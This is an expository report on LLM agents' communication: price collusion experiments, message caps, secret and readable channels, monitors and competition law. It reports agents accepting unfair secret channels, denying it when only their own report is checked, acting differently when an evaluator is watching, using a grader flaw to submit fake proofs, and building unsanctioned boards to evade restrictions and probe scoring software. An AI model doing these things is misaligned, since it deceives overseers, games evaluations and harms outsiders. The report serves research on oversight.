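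Talk of coordination is poor evidence of a working cartel because, as Farrell and Rabin pointed out, even a seller that plans to cheat gains by proposing one. The results from the Qwen3-8B agents may not carry over to price-fixing, however, since the model is small and the agents traded an asset instead of setting prices. Neither Agrawal and colleagues' experiment nor the one in the LessWrong post forced a seller to cheat, so the sellers in them might have punished a cheater.

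The remedy for a high price may depend on whether sellers would punish a rival for cutting it, though customers pay the same either way. If nobody would respond to a price cut, one seller that tries a lower price can profit and start to bring the market price down. If rivals would punish the cut, a regulator has to weaken the punishment or make collusion less profitable.

### Messages compared with everything else

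Agrawal and colleagues' auction allows the most direct comparison, because the market stayed the same. Allowing messages raised the average trade price by $2.81, as did using GPT-4.1 sellers instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. Oversight lowered the price by $4.28. The executive's note, a single paragraph from the seller's own company, raised it by $5.74, more than allowing messages between competitors did. The differences for messaging and model choice are uncertain, while those for oversight and the note are much clearer.

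The other experiments used different markets, but the scale from the competitive price (0) to the cartel price (100) shows roughly how large their effects were.

| Change | Effect on the average price, in points |
|---|---|
| Two GPT-4 sellers can talk (Han and colleagues) | About +50 |
| Five sellers instead of two (Keppo and colleagues) | −47 |
| One of two sellers can't see its rival's prices (Keppo and colleagues) | −50 |
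| A Q-learning program that has stopped learning replaces one seller (Keppo and colleagues) | −65 |
| A smaller model replaces one seller (Keppo and colleagues) | −6 |
| The prompt mentions undercutting instead of protecting profits (Garra) | −74 |

Conversation had a large effect in Han and colleagues' market, but so did several changes unrelated to messaging. If a messaging channel were closed, sellers would still have the prompts, data and similar models that can produce high prices without communication.

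The evidence on messages also comes from older models than the evidence on silent pricing: GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the small Qwen3-8B, and the 13 models in the chat auctions, all of them from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might write more persuasive proposals and be better at noticing and punishing a cheat, but they might also be more likely to refuse to fix prices.

Messages may matter most in markets with many sellers, where collusion without them tends to break down. Keppo and colleagues' five sellers, which could not message one another, never settled on a common price, while the asking prices of Agrawal and colleagues' five sellers moved closer together when they could. The two markets differ in too many ways to attribute that difference to messaging, and none of these experiments varied both the number of sellers and their ability to send messages.

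## Limits on the number and length of messages

Closing a channel between rivals would stop warnings as well as price-fixing, so an overseer might prefer to limit its use. A *message cap* is a limit on the number, length or rounds of messages that rivals may exchange. An overseer could also limit how many others each rival can talk to, or charge for every message. Some of the experiments above had caps, such as one sentence per round, 500 tokens per turn or three exchanges before each pricing decision. But these experiments compared talking with not talking, so they don't show how a tighter cap would have changed the results.

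| Cap on | What it could prevent | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Regular reports, long bargaining | One message proposing a price |
| Length | Evidence, detailed terms | A price, a threat or a code word |
| Rounds | Questions, counter-offers, second thoughts | A take-it-or-leave-it proposal |
| Partners | A pact that includes every rival | Pacts between pairs, messages passed along |
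| Price per message | Talk that is worth less than the fee | Talk that is worth more |

A cap on the number of messages hurts rivals most when they can't see what the others are doing, as with developers that test their models privately. Suppose a breach shows up only in a monthly report that the rival can check. By the earlier calculation, a cap of one report a year would raise the minimum discount factor from 0.33 to 0.91. For sellers with visible prices, the minimum would stay at 0.33.

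A cap on partners has to be very tight to prevent an industry-wide pact. If five developers can each talk to only one other, at most two pairs can form, and no message can reach everyone. With two partners each, the five can form a ring, and any message can reach all of them in two steps. The one-partner cap would also keep a warning from reaching most of the industry.

### How little a price pact needs

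A cap on message length cannot block a simple price-fixing pact if it still allows useful messages. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Seven bits can distinguish 128 possibilities, enough to name one of 100 prices. Adding a second price, to be charged if anyone cheats, makes 10,000 combinations and takes 14 bits. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits, so one token is enough to specify both prices.

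Sharing a safety evaluation takes far more data than colluding does. One page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and a rival that wants to repeat a test may need many pages of prompts, settings and answers. A tight cap on message length may therefore hurt safety sharing more than collusion. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

A warning without evidence can be as short as a price. Naming one technique to avoid from a list of 100 also takes 7 bits. The cap leaves no room for evidence, and a rival has reason to doubt a warning without it. In the Crawford and Sobel example with a bias of 0.1, the speaker could credibly send only two distinct messages, which is one bit. A longer message would have told the listener nothing more unless it contained something the listener could check.

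A cap can also make honest evidence look selective, because a developer with room for only one test result may seem to have picked the worst one. Rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests beforehand, since ten pass-or-fail results would then take only 10 bits. The reader would still have to trust the sender or repeat the tests.

*Communication and Market Sharing*, a laboratory experiment on dividing up markets, supports part of this argument. Prices rose substantially when firms could make non-binding statements of intent, which need no supporting documents, but only slightly when firms could exchange verifiable information about what they had already done.

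### What a conversation adds to a cartel

A bit count measures how much rivals must send once they know what to propose, but working out what to propose may take a much longer conversation. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this with students who played a pricing game in pairs, with a new opponent each time.

Each game had two periods. In the first, a seller could gain by undercutting a high price. In the second, both sellers could settle on the same low, medium or high price, earning 30, 90 or 120 each, and neither would gain by changing its price alone. The sellers could therefore use the second period to reward or punish each other for what they did in the first.

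If both sellers charged the high price throughout, each earned 60 in the first period and 120 in the second, for a total of 180. A seller that undercut the other by charging the medium price in the first period earned 114 in that period. If the pair then settled on the medium price, the cheat finished with 204, more than it would have earned by keeping to the high price. If they settled on the low price, it finished with 144, so only the threat of the low price made cheating unprofitable.

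Players could not communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4 percent of them chose the high price in the first period. The groups then got different communication channels.

| Channel in games 11 to 20 | Share choosing the high price in the first period |
|---|---|
| None | Stayed close to zero |
| A menu for suggesting first-period prices | Rose, then fell almost to zero |
| A menu that also covered the second period | Rose, then fell to 12% |
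| Free chat before the game | Rose, fell, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before the game and between periods | Rose and stayed high |

The larger menu let players state the whole pact, which consisted of one price for the first period, one for the second if both complied, and one for the second if they didn't. There are 27 such plans, so specifying one takes less than 5 bits. Players used the menu to threaten punishment, but the punishments they chose were too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

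Players who could chat freely came up with better threats. Cooper and Kühn estimate that sending a credible threat made a player 40 percent less likely to cheat, and receiving one made a player 26 percent less likely. A promise to be trustworthy reduced cheating by 19 percent among senders but not among recipients.

The restricted channels prevented most of the collusion, which suggests that a cap on messages would reduce it. But the menus limited the players' vocabulary, the length of their messages and their chance to reply all at once, so the experiment can't show which restriction mattered. A player with a short free-text message could have written "High now, or I go Low next period", which is a complete and sufficiently harsh threat. A language model may also need less discussion than a student to think of it, although most of the pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish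 cheating at all.

The advantage of a menu over a length limit is that its designer can include safety topics and leave out prices. Rivals could still misuse it by agreeing on a code. A form with ten pass-or-fail boxes can be filled in 1,024 ways, which is more than enough to encode one of 100 prices.

### Talking again after someone cheats

The last row of the table contradicts a standard prediction that a pact between two sellers should collapse if they can talk after one of them has cheated. Punishment hurts the punisher too, so the sellers should agree to skip it. If they expect to do that, the original threat of punishment isn't credible.

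Players did try to talk their way out of punishments, and cheats who had this option lost less money than those in the other groups that could communicate. But the players they had cheated also used the chat to reproach them, often enthusiastically. Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches were a cheap and effective punishment. A cap that allowed talk only before the game would have prevented them. It isn't clear that reproaches would deter a language model as they deterred the students.

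Charging for messages also discourages second conversations, which could make a cartel stronger. In the earlier sellers' game, each seller gets 4 per round at the high price and 2 at the low one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a meeting to set up the pact is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, to each seller. If they punish cheating with one round of low prices, a meeting to cancel the punishment is worth only 2. A fee per seller between 2 and 20 could therefore deter the second meeting without deterring the first, making the threat of punishment more credible.

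When a meeting costs each seller less than 2, the sellers will hold both meetings, and a seller who cheats can expect to be forgiven. When it costs between 2 and 20, they will pay for the first meeting but not the second, so the threat of punishment is credible. Only a fee above 20 prevents the pact. McCutcheon made a similar argument in 1997, treating a ban on discussing prices as a cost of communication.

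Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?*, tested this in laboratory markets with two sellers, where messages were free, cheap or expensive. Sellers sent fewer messages when they had to pay, but their agreements were more stable and prices were significantly higher. However, the results didn't support McCutcheon's explanation. Sellers may have taken paid messages more seriously than free ones, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, an overseer would have been wrong to conclude from the drop in messages that buyers were better off.

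A fee too low to stop price-fixing might also stop warnings, because most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people. If a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points and the accident would cost the sender 4, sending it is worth 0.4 to the sender. A fee of 3 would deter the sender and make the price pact in this example easier to enforce. Exempting warnings would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to check which messages were warnings.

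### What more rounds can achieve

Limiting rounds can also reduce how much rivals learn from each other. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information and could apparently say everything at once.

An example that Krishna and Morgan published in 2004 uses the same numbers as the earlier one, in which developer A wanted B to be slightly too cautious and could say only whether the danger was above or below 0.3. With more rounds, they can do the following:

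1. A says whether the danger is above or below 0.2. If it is below, B chooses a caution level of 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, both name a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, add the two and take the remainder after dividing by 9. Neither side can influence the result as long as the other picks at random.
3. If the remainder is 4 or less, A says whether the danger is above or below 0.4, and B chooses 0.7 or 0.3. Otherwise they stop talking and B chooses 0.6.

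The lottery discourages A from exaggerating the danger. When the danger is exactly 0.2, A wants a caution level of 0.3. The message "below" leads to a level of 0.1, a squared loss of 0.04. The message "above" leads to 0.3 with probability 5/9 and 0.6 with probability 4/9, so the expected loss is 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04. If the danger is lower than 0.2, A does better by sending "below".

B's expected squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, less than 3 percent, and A's expected loss falls by the same amount. The gain is small in this case, but A and B need to exchange only a few bits to get it. Limiting each of them to one message would prevent the gain even if the messages could be long, whereas a strict limit on length wouldn't prevent it if they had several rounds.

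A sender may have another reason to spread a conversation over several messages when the listener can check its evidence. The economist Forges analyses an example in which an expert, whatever its information, does better by talking first and certifying that information later. Similarly, a developer might describe a danger in general terms, find out whether its rival is exposed to it, and only then share the proof.

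### Language models with 64 tokens

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave groups of cooperating agents budgets of 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. Messages that were too long weren't delivered. In one task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry it needed. The agent with the manual could send as many entries as would fit or wait for the other to ask.

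With a 64-token limit, two Qwen models each got all 100 cases right when the second agent asked first, but only 74 when the first agent sent entries from its manual without being asked. The question let the agents use their limited tokens for relevant information. This advantage disappeared when the first agent used a compact code in a fixed order, because the whole manual then fitted into one message.

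More tokens didn't always help. With 1,024 entries, the compact manual fit into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly with it. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer, and also when it asked for a single entry with a 64-token budget. Gemma did slightly worse when it had to ask for entries than when it received them unrequested, and it left out the necessary question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

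Short summaries can leave out information that agents need to reach the right answer. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew what had arrived. Their combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases when they shared only their estimates of the chance that the order and delivery matched, and in all 60 when they shared the specifications.

A cap that left room only for a risk score could keep even two honest developers from discovering a danger. Suppose developer A knows which of two safeguards a model uses, and developer B knows which of the two a new attack defeats. If each thinks the safeguard the other knows about is equally likely to be either one, each can honestly report only a 50 percent chance that the attack will work. They would learn nothing from exchanging those estimates, but they could tell whether the attack works by naming the safeguards.

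These agents were on the same side, so their failures came from lost information or poor reasoning, not lying. Rivals face the same limits on what a short message can carry. Asking first may help rivals less, because a developer that asks about the dangers of a technique reveals that it may be using the technique. A cartel can also use a compact code to fit its terms into a short message.

### Limits on turns and partners

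Cooperation can also fail when agents talk freely about the wrong things. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents with private calendars had to arrange meetings while disturbing existing appointments as little as possible. They had up to 15 turns to talk before each meeting and could send any number of messages. A separate set-up with a prying agent allowed six turns and 100 messages, but the researchers didn't test the effect of changing those limits.

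Models that sent more messages didn't reliably produce better schedules. In the version where some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini sent 3.44 messages for each successful booking and had an average avoidable cost of 1.49. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent 3.24 and had a cost of 0.38. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for the other models, so its teammates had less information to work with.

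Two simple programs in the same benchmark show how limiting the content of messages can increase their number. In one, every participant sent the organiser its full list of costs, which took two messages per booking, and every meeting went ahead. In the other, participants could only accept or reject one proposed time after another, which took 7.3 messages per booking, and 37 percent of the bookings failed. The programs also differed in other ways, so shorter messages don't explain the whole gap.

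The successful program depends on agents sharing information that competitors may want to keep private. An agent that sends a rival its full costs gives away a bargaining advantage, and competition authorities treat costs as sensitive information. Zou and colleagues also assume that agents report truthfully, but rivals often have reason not to.

Limiting how many partners each agent has might protect a group from bad information. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for groups in which any agent may turn against the others partway through a task. The system limits how many agents each agent can send messages to and receive messages from, and it chooses the links again in every round. It scores each agent based on its own answers and its neighbours', then removes agents with low scores. It ranks the possible links between the remaining agents by the product of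 the two agents' scores, and adds the highest-ranked links until it reaches the limits.

The system did better than earlier methods on five benchmarks, both with hostile agents and with limited links. But it chooses everyone's partners, whereas rival developers choose their own, and two that wanted to collude would use their limited links to reach each other. The system also learns from whether the group gets the right answer. If it learned from the sellers' combined profit instead, training would favor connecting the best colluders. Limited links could also make rivals more suspicious, as in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, where players rarely cooperated when they knew they couldn't hear everyone.

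### Testing a cap between rivals

None of the experiments described so far varies a limit on messages between competing agents and also measures safety. Researchers could test the inference about length with a game that includes both kinds of coordination. Groups of four agents, each working for a different owner, would set prices and decide when to release a system with a hidden danger. Some would receive real evidence of the danger and others a false alarm, and all could lie. They would use the same channel to discuss both decisions. The researchers would randomly assign each group to one of eight versions of the game, which combine a limit of 8, 64 or 1,024 tokens per message, or no limit, with either one round of messages or several.

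Experiments on message caps would need to compare prices with the competitive level and measure how often agents act on real dangers, how often they believe false alarms, and how much harm people outside the game suffer. The agents should play long enough to develop codes, since a cap that works in the first game might fail in the fiftieth. The experiments would also need many groups. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent in the share of real dangers that agents act on requires about 93 groups per version, and several of the pricing experiments above had ten runs or fewer.

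If the inference is right, cutting the limit from 1,024 tokens to 8 should make agents ignore more real dangers but barely change prices. If prices fall too, as Cooper and Kühn's results with menus suggest they might, an overseer would have to weigh lower prices against missed warnings. If the number of rounds matters more than the number of tokens, it might be better to keep messages short but let the reader ask a question.

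## Secret channels, open message boards and oversight

An overseer can also control who reads the messages instead of limiting their number. A readable channel lets an overseer or participants outside the conversation see messages that a private channel would hide from them. Rivals can still share as much evidence as they want, but a readable channel protects outsiders only if someone reads the messages and can act on them.

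### Who accepts a secret channel

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would take a private channel that they knew to be unfair and were free to decline. Their agents played two games, each with four players:

- In *Liar's Bar*, a card game, players lay one to three cards face down and claim that they all match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination.
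- In *Cleanup*, players collect apples beside a river. Pollution in the river stops new apples from growing, so somebody has to clean it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

One player was offered a tool, either a private messaging channel or a set of strategic hints for two players. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the player could refuse it without penalty. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

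Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The table gives the results for the messaging channel.

| Model | Accepted when the offer said "unfair" | Alliances formed | Accepted under neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% |
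| Seven other open-weight models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models that accepted had understood the offer. GPT-4.1 mentioned an unfair advantage in 90 percent of the 40 explanations it gave for accepting. The two models that refused did so largely because of the wording, since both accepted the same channel when the description left out its unfairness. Raising ethical concerns in the offer had the opposite effect on the eight larger models, which then accepted at most 3 percent of the time, although three of the four small models still accepted in most cases.

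Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms, so its refusals don't show that it distinguished fair tools from unfair ones. Qwen2.5-72B did distinguish between them.

### Why one refusal can block an alliance

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the channel every time it was offered, but they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 70 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. Claude refused every invitation, so most of their alliances never started. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the safety of a group depends on which models are in it as well as how often each one refuses.

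This protection is limited, because a refusal blocks only the alliances proposed to the model that refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1, and almost all of its alliances went ahead. Among the larger open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B also refused every invitation, but the other three chose one another and formed every alliance they proposed.

The rules also allowed only one proposal per offer. Every model in GPT-4.1's group except Claude accepted all the invitations it received, so a player that was refused would probably have found a partner if it could have asked someone else. A model that refused also had no way to warn the other players.

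### What changes when an evaluator is watching

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models and varied what the prompt said about an outside evaluator. Each figure below is the share of 50 offers in which a model accepted the channel.

| Model | Unfair, no evaluator mentioned | Unfair, evaluator can see the decision | Neutral, no evaluator mentioned | Neutral, evaluator can see the decision | Neutral, evaluator can't see it |
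|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The two OpenAI models rarely accepted the channel when the offer called it unfair, but they always accepted it under neutral wording, even when an evaluator could see their decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who couldn't see its choice. Claude Opus 5's 20 percent acceptance rate comes from accepting all ten offers in one version of the prompt and none in the other four.

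The results for the strategic hints differ again. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted unfair hints 68 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A test with only one tool could therefore have ranked either model above the other, depending on the tool.

The researchers then asked models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had accepted it. They tested each of 114 acceptances under four conditions, varying whether the observer could check the record and whether admitting the acceptance would lose the model points. The models denied it in 72 of the 456 cases and kept the tool in 65 of those. All but two of the denials came when the observer could see only the model's own report. Claude Sonnet 5 always lied in that situation, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

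An overseer that wants to know whether two agents have a private channel should therefore check the system's records instead of asking the agents. Taking points away for admitting to the channel made less difference than the record did, and GPT-5.5 denied having the channel less often when this penalty applied.

### What the pairs did with the channel

Zeng and Rudzicz ran the full games with four small open-weight models to see what happened after an alliance formed. Over 31 games of Liar's Bar, they logged 1,869 private messages, all between LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They counted typical phrases and found that 80 percent of the messages revealed the sender's cards, 74 percent promised not to challenge the partner, 74 percent named a player to attack, and many did all three.

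The phrase count measures the agents' wording, not their competence. In three of the published excerpts, the sender names itself as a target. But the pair largely kept their most important promise, which was not to challenge each other. They did so 98 percent of the time before they had the channel and 31 percent of the time afterwards. As a result, their bluffs succeeded more often, though they bluffed only slightly more.

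| Average score per game | Before the channel | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, the pair | 10.3 | 31.8 |
| Liar's Bar, the other two | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, the pair | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Cleanup, the other two | 5.5 | 0.3 |

Collusion, as defined earlier, benefits the rivals at the expense of outsiders, but neither game's scores clearly show both effects. In Liar's Bar, the pair tripled its score, while the other players, who had little to lose, scored about the same as before. In Cleanup, the other players lost nearly all their points, and the pair's score fell slightly, which may have been chance. The pair zapped as often as before, so its members had probably just stopped zapping each other and kept the other two players frozen. A regulator looking for unusual profits would have missed the Cleanup alliance, even though it did more harm.

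These games compare a secret channel with no channel. None includes a channel that the other players can read, so the results can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being able to talk at all.

### Collusion in words and in deeds

A private conversation between agents can sound like a conspiracy without changing what they do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents write separately from what they do. The agents are meant to work as a team on tasks such as dividing up software jobs or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They aren't rivals, but two of them may start to favour each other over the rest.

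The measure of actions is based on *regret*, the extra reward an agent could have had by changing only its own choice. If an agent's job earns it 5 and the best alternative would have earned 8, its regret is 3. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the pair's average regret. If each member of the pair has a regret of 1 and each other agent has a regret of 3, the advantage is 2.

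For words, a language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. The two measures together give four possibilities:

| | The pair gains an advantage | The pair gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages look collusive** | Direct collusion | Collusion "on paper" |
| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion | Ordinary teamwork |

Two agents running on Kimi K2 planned to collude after researchers instructed them to maximise their joint reward. But they gained little, even when they could choose jobs before everyone else, because they passed over better jobs that were still available.

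The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. The researchers ran it ten times with each of 19 models and compared every run with one in which the whole team shared a single public channel.

Eleven of the 19 models had a higher coalition advantage with the private channel. The paper's summary presents this as evidence that most models have a propensity to collude, but the conclusion in its statistical appendix is more cautious. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to score higher or lower, 11 or more would score higher about a third of the time. The average gain in coalition advantage was 0.31, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it could easily be zero. The score for words rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. On average, then, the private channel changed what agents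 wrote but had no detectable effect on what they did.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, which would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time. The instruction seems to have mattered more than the channel, much as the executive's note mattered more than messaging in Agrawal and colleagues' auction.

GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. In 50 runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 without any instruction to collude. But the researchers had picked this model because its first results were high, so a second high result is less surprising.

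Both measures can also count teamwork as collusion. A private channel helps two agents avoid choosing the same job, which could lower their regret even if they don't plan to exploit the others. The judge's scores partly reflected writing style, since terse models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than talkative ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers also sometimes disagreed about which conversations were collusive, especially when judging whether agents were planning to deceive others.

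### Letting somebody read the private channel

In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told two agents to collude and, in half of the runs, had a second model read their private messages. When that model found the agents dividing up jobs, it reported this on the public board. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.7 to 6.1, but it excludes zero.

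This is the most direct evidence here that a readable channel is safer than a private one, but it doesn't separate the effect of reading the messages from the effect of reporting them. The agents who stood to lose received the report while they could still change their plans. A monitor that only logged the messages might have achieved much less.

The monitor also had instructions to flag any private agreement about who does what, whether or not it hurt anyone. That rule might be sensible for two sellers, but it would also flag a private agreement between two developers on which safety tests each will run, so they would need to have such conversations where others could read them.

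Some deception happens on channels that everybody can already read. In another test, hostile agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings, and other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent could see an official record of the colleague's calendar, none believed the claim, even though the hostile agents kept repeating it. A common record of test results might also stop developers from believing each other's false warnings, if they could agree on who keeps it.

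Some agents need closer attention than others. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little.

### A hundred agents and a public board

Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment with open communication. Jack Clark, a co-founder of DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, describes it in *Import AI 472*. 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of them unsolved. The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading software accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

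After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the grading software that let fake proofs pass. Once accepted, these proofs went into the library, where every other agent could see them. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems, at about twice its earlier pace.

DeepMind sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Response | Share of agents |
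|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 refused to use it. They warned others in private and in public, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One stopped working in protest. Some of the agents that used the exploit also reported the flaw.

None of this stopped the cheating, partly because nobody at the time was reading the complaints that agents could send to the organisers. The agents also had no way to challenge a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Each accepted proof took its problem out of the pool, so a rival could cheat with far less effort and waste an honest agent's work on the same problem. Several agents that had hesitated to cheat gave this as their reason for joining in. Others saw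 false proofs pass and decided that the threat of losing credit was a bluff.

Speed also mattered. One public warning that Clark quotes came too late for anyone to act on, because it reported that all the problems had already been solved.

A refusal had more effect in the secret-tools games than in the swarm, because no alliance could start without the partner's consent. In the swarm, an agent could cheat alone, and a single false proof closed a problem for everyone. Even if 99 of 100 agents had been honest, one cheat that was fast enough could have closed every remaining problem.

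The public board and library made the cheating easy for people to reconstruct afterwards, but they also helped it spread. An organiser who had been reading the complaints could have paused the grading. This was one run with copies of one model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how other groups would behave.

### Message boards that agents made for themselves

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents found channels that nobody had intended them to have, whereas the agents in DeepMind's experiment used the channels they were given.

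The earlier one took place in mid-June on an obscure German wiki. The researchers who discovered it, quoted by Clark, counted 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task involved looking things up online, and they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. They used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out. The company later acknowledged the incident and said it was working on rules for disclosing such cases.

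The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated it for METR, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the software that scored their test worked, and less at stealing the answers.

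In both cases, the agents used the exchange to break a task's rules and do better on it, as some of DeepMind's agents did. They had the same owner and, as far as the reports show, no hidden goal. Agents working for rival owners would have less reason to share answers, but they might still share an interest in misleading whoever scores them.

Both incidents also show that a readable record achieves little by itself. Anyone on the internet could have read the wiki. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

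To address such problems, DeepMind's researchers recommend official channels that people and other agents can audit, graduated penalties, and a way to settle disputes. Clark adds that agents otherwise tend to improvise their own channels. The argument is plausible, because an overseer is more likely to read a board it set up than one it doesn't know about. But an official board doesn't stop agents from looking for another, and in DeepMind's experiment the exploit spread through the official library, so the recommendation depends on the penalties and on people reading what agents post.

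### Remedies borrowed from cartel cases

Competition authorities have spent decades trying to break up groups that communicate in secret. Idowu and colleagues classify the authorities' methods and propose versions for AI agents. Four of these apply directly to communication channels between rivals.

**Monitoring.** A platform would log messages, actions and changes to agents' memory by default. Software would screen the logs continuously, and weak signs of collusion would lead to closer scrutiny before any penalty. Random audits would supplement this, so that agents couldn't predict when they would be checked. Idowu and colleagues add that the team that tunes agents for performance shouldn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion. The main objection is that agents may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to collude.

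**Sanctions** for people and companies include fines, prison and exclusion from public contracts. An agent could lose points, access to a channel or the right to take part. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. That rule would be harder to use against sellers that already charge the same high price, since none of them is above the average.

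Punishing an agent also requires identifying it. A company can't easily change its identity after a fine, but a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy in minutes. Penalizing the owner would avoid this problem, but it could be unfair if the collusion emerged from training and the owner neither asked for it nor knew about it.

Under leniency rules, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in the European truck cartel case. The offer works by making members distrust each other. Suppose a price pact is worth 20 to each of two sellers. If one informs, it gives up the pact but pays nothing, and the other pays a fine *F*. If a seller thinks its partner will stay silent with probability *p*, staying silent is worth 20*p* − *F*(1 − *p*) on average. Informing is worth 0, so staying silent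 is better only if *p* is above *F*/(20 + *F*), which is 50 percent for a fine of 20 and 75 percent for a fine of 60. A private channel could help the sellers reach that level of trust by letting them reassure each other.

A related proposal by Banerjee (2023) protects a seller that cuts its price. If rivals punish the seller by cutting their own prices, the platform makes up its lost revenue. In theory, the promise alone breaks the cartel, so the platform never has to pay. But most of the prompted agents that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish price cuts, so insurance against retaliation would change little for sellers like them.

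Platforms could also reward agents for reporting others. DeepMind's swarm suggests that some models will do this without a reward, and that it is harder to get someone to check the reports and act on them. Rewards might also lead agents to accuse competitors falsely, or to take turns colluding and informing. An agent that drifted into high prices through training may be unable to report its own collusion, because nothing in it represents its behavior as collusion.

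**Market design.** A platform can change what rivals see by using sealed bids, reporting prices late or only as averages, or changing agents' names between rounds. It can also keep bringing in newcomers and different models. Keppo and colleagues' pricing results support mixing models, at least when the models differ enough.

These measures work against price pacts because sellers can't respond to cheating they can't see. They would weaken a safety pact between developers for the same reason. Idowu and colleagues point out that restricting messages can also interfere with the other remedies, because an agent that can't send messages may be unable to report collusion. A platform could avoid some of these problems by hiding prices from competitors while showing them whether each developer has completed the tests it agreed to run.

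## Competition law and talks between AI developers

Rival developers that want a safety pact must consider whether it would be legal. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business deal restrains trade a little, so courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

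### How American courts sort agreements between rivals

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the usual example, but agreements to divide up customers or limit output also count. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

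Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can sue even when federal officials see no problem, and the Justice Department can prosecute per se offences as crimes.

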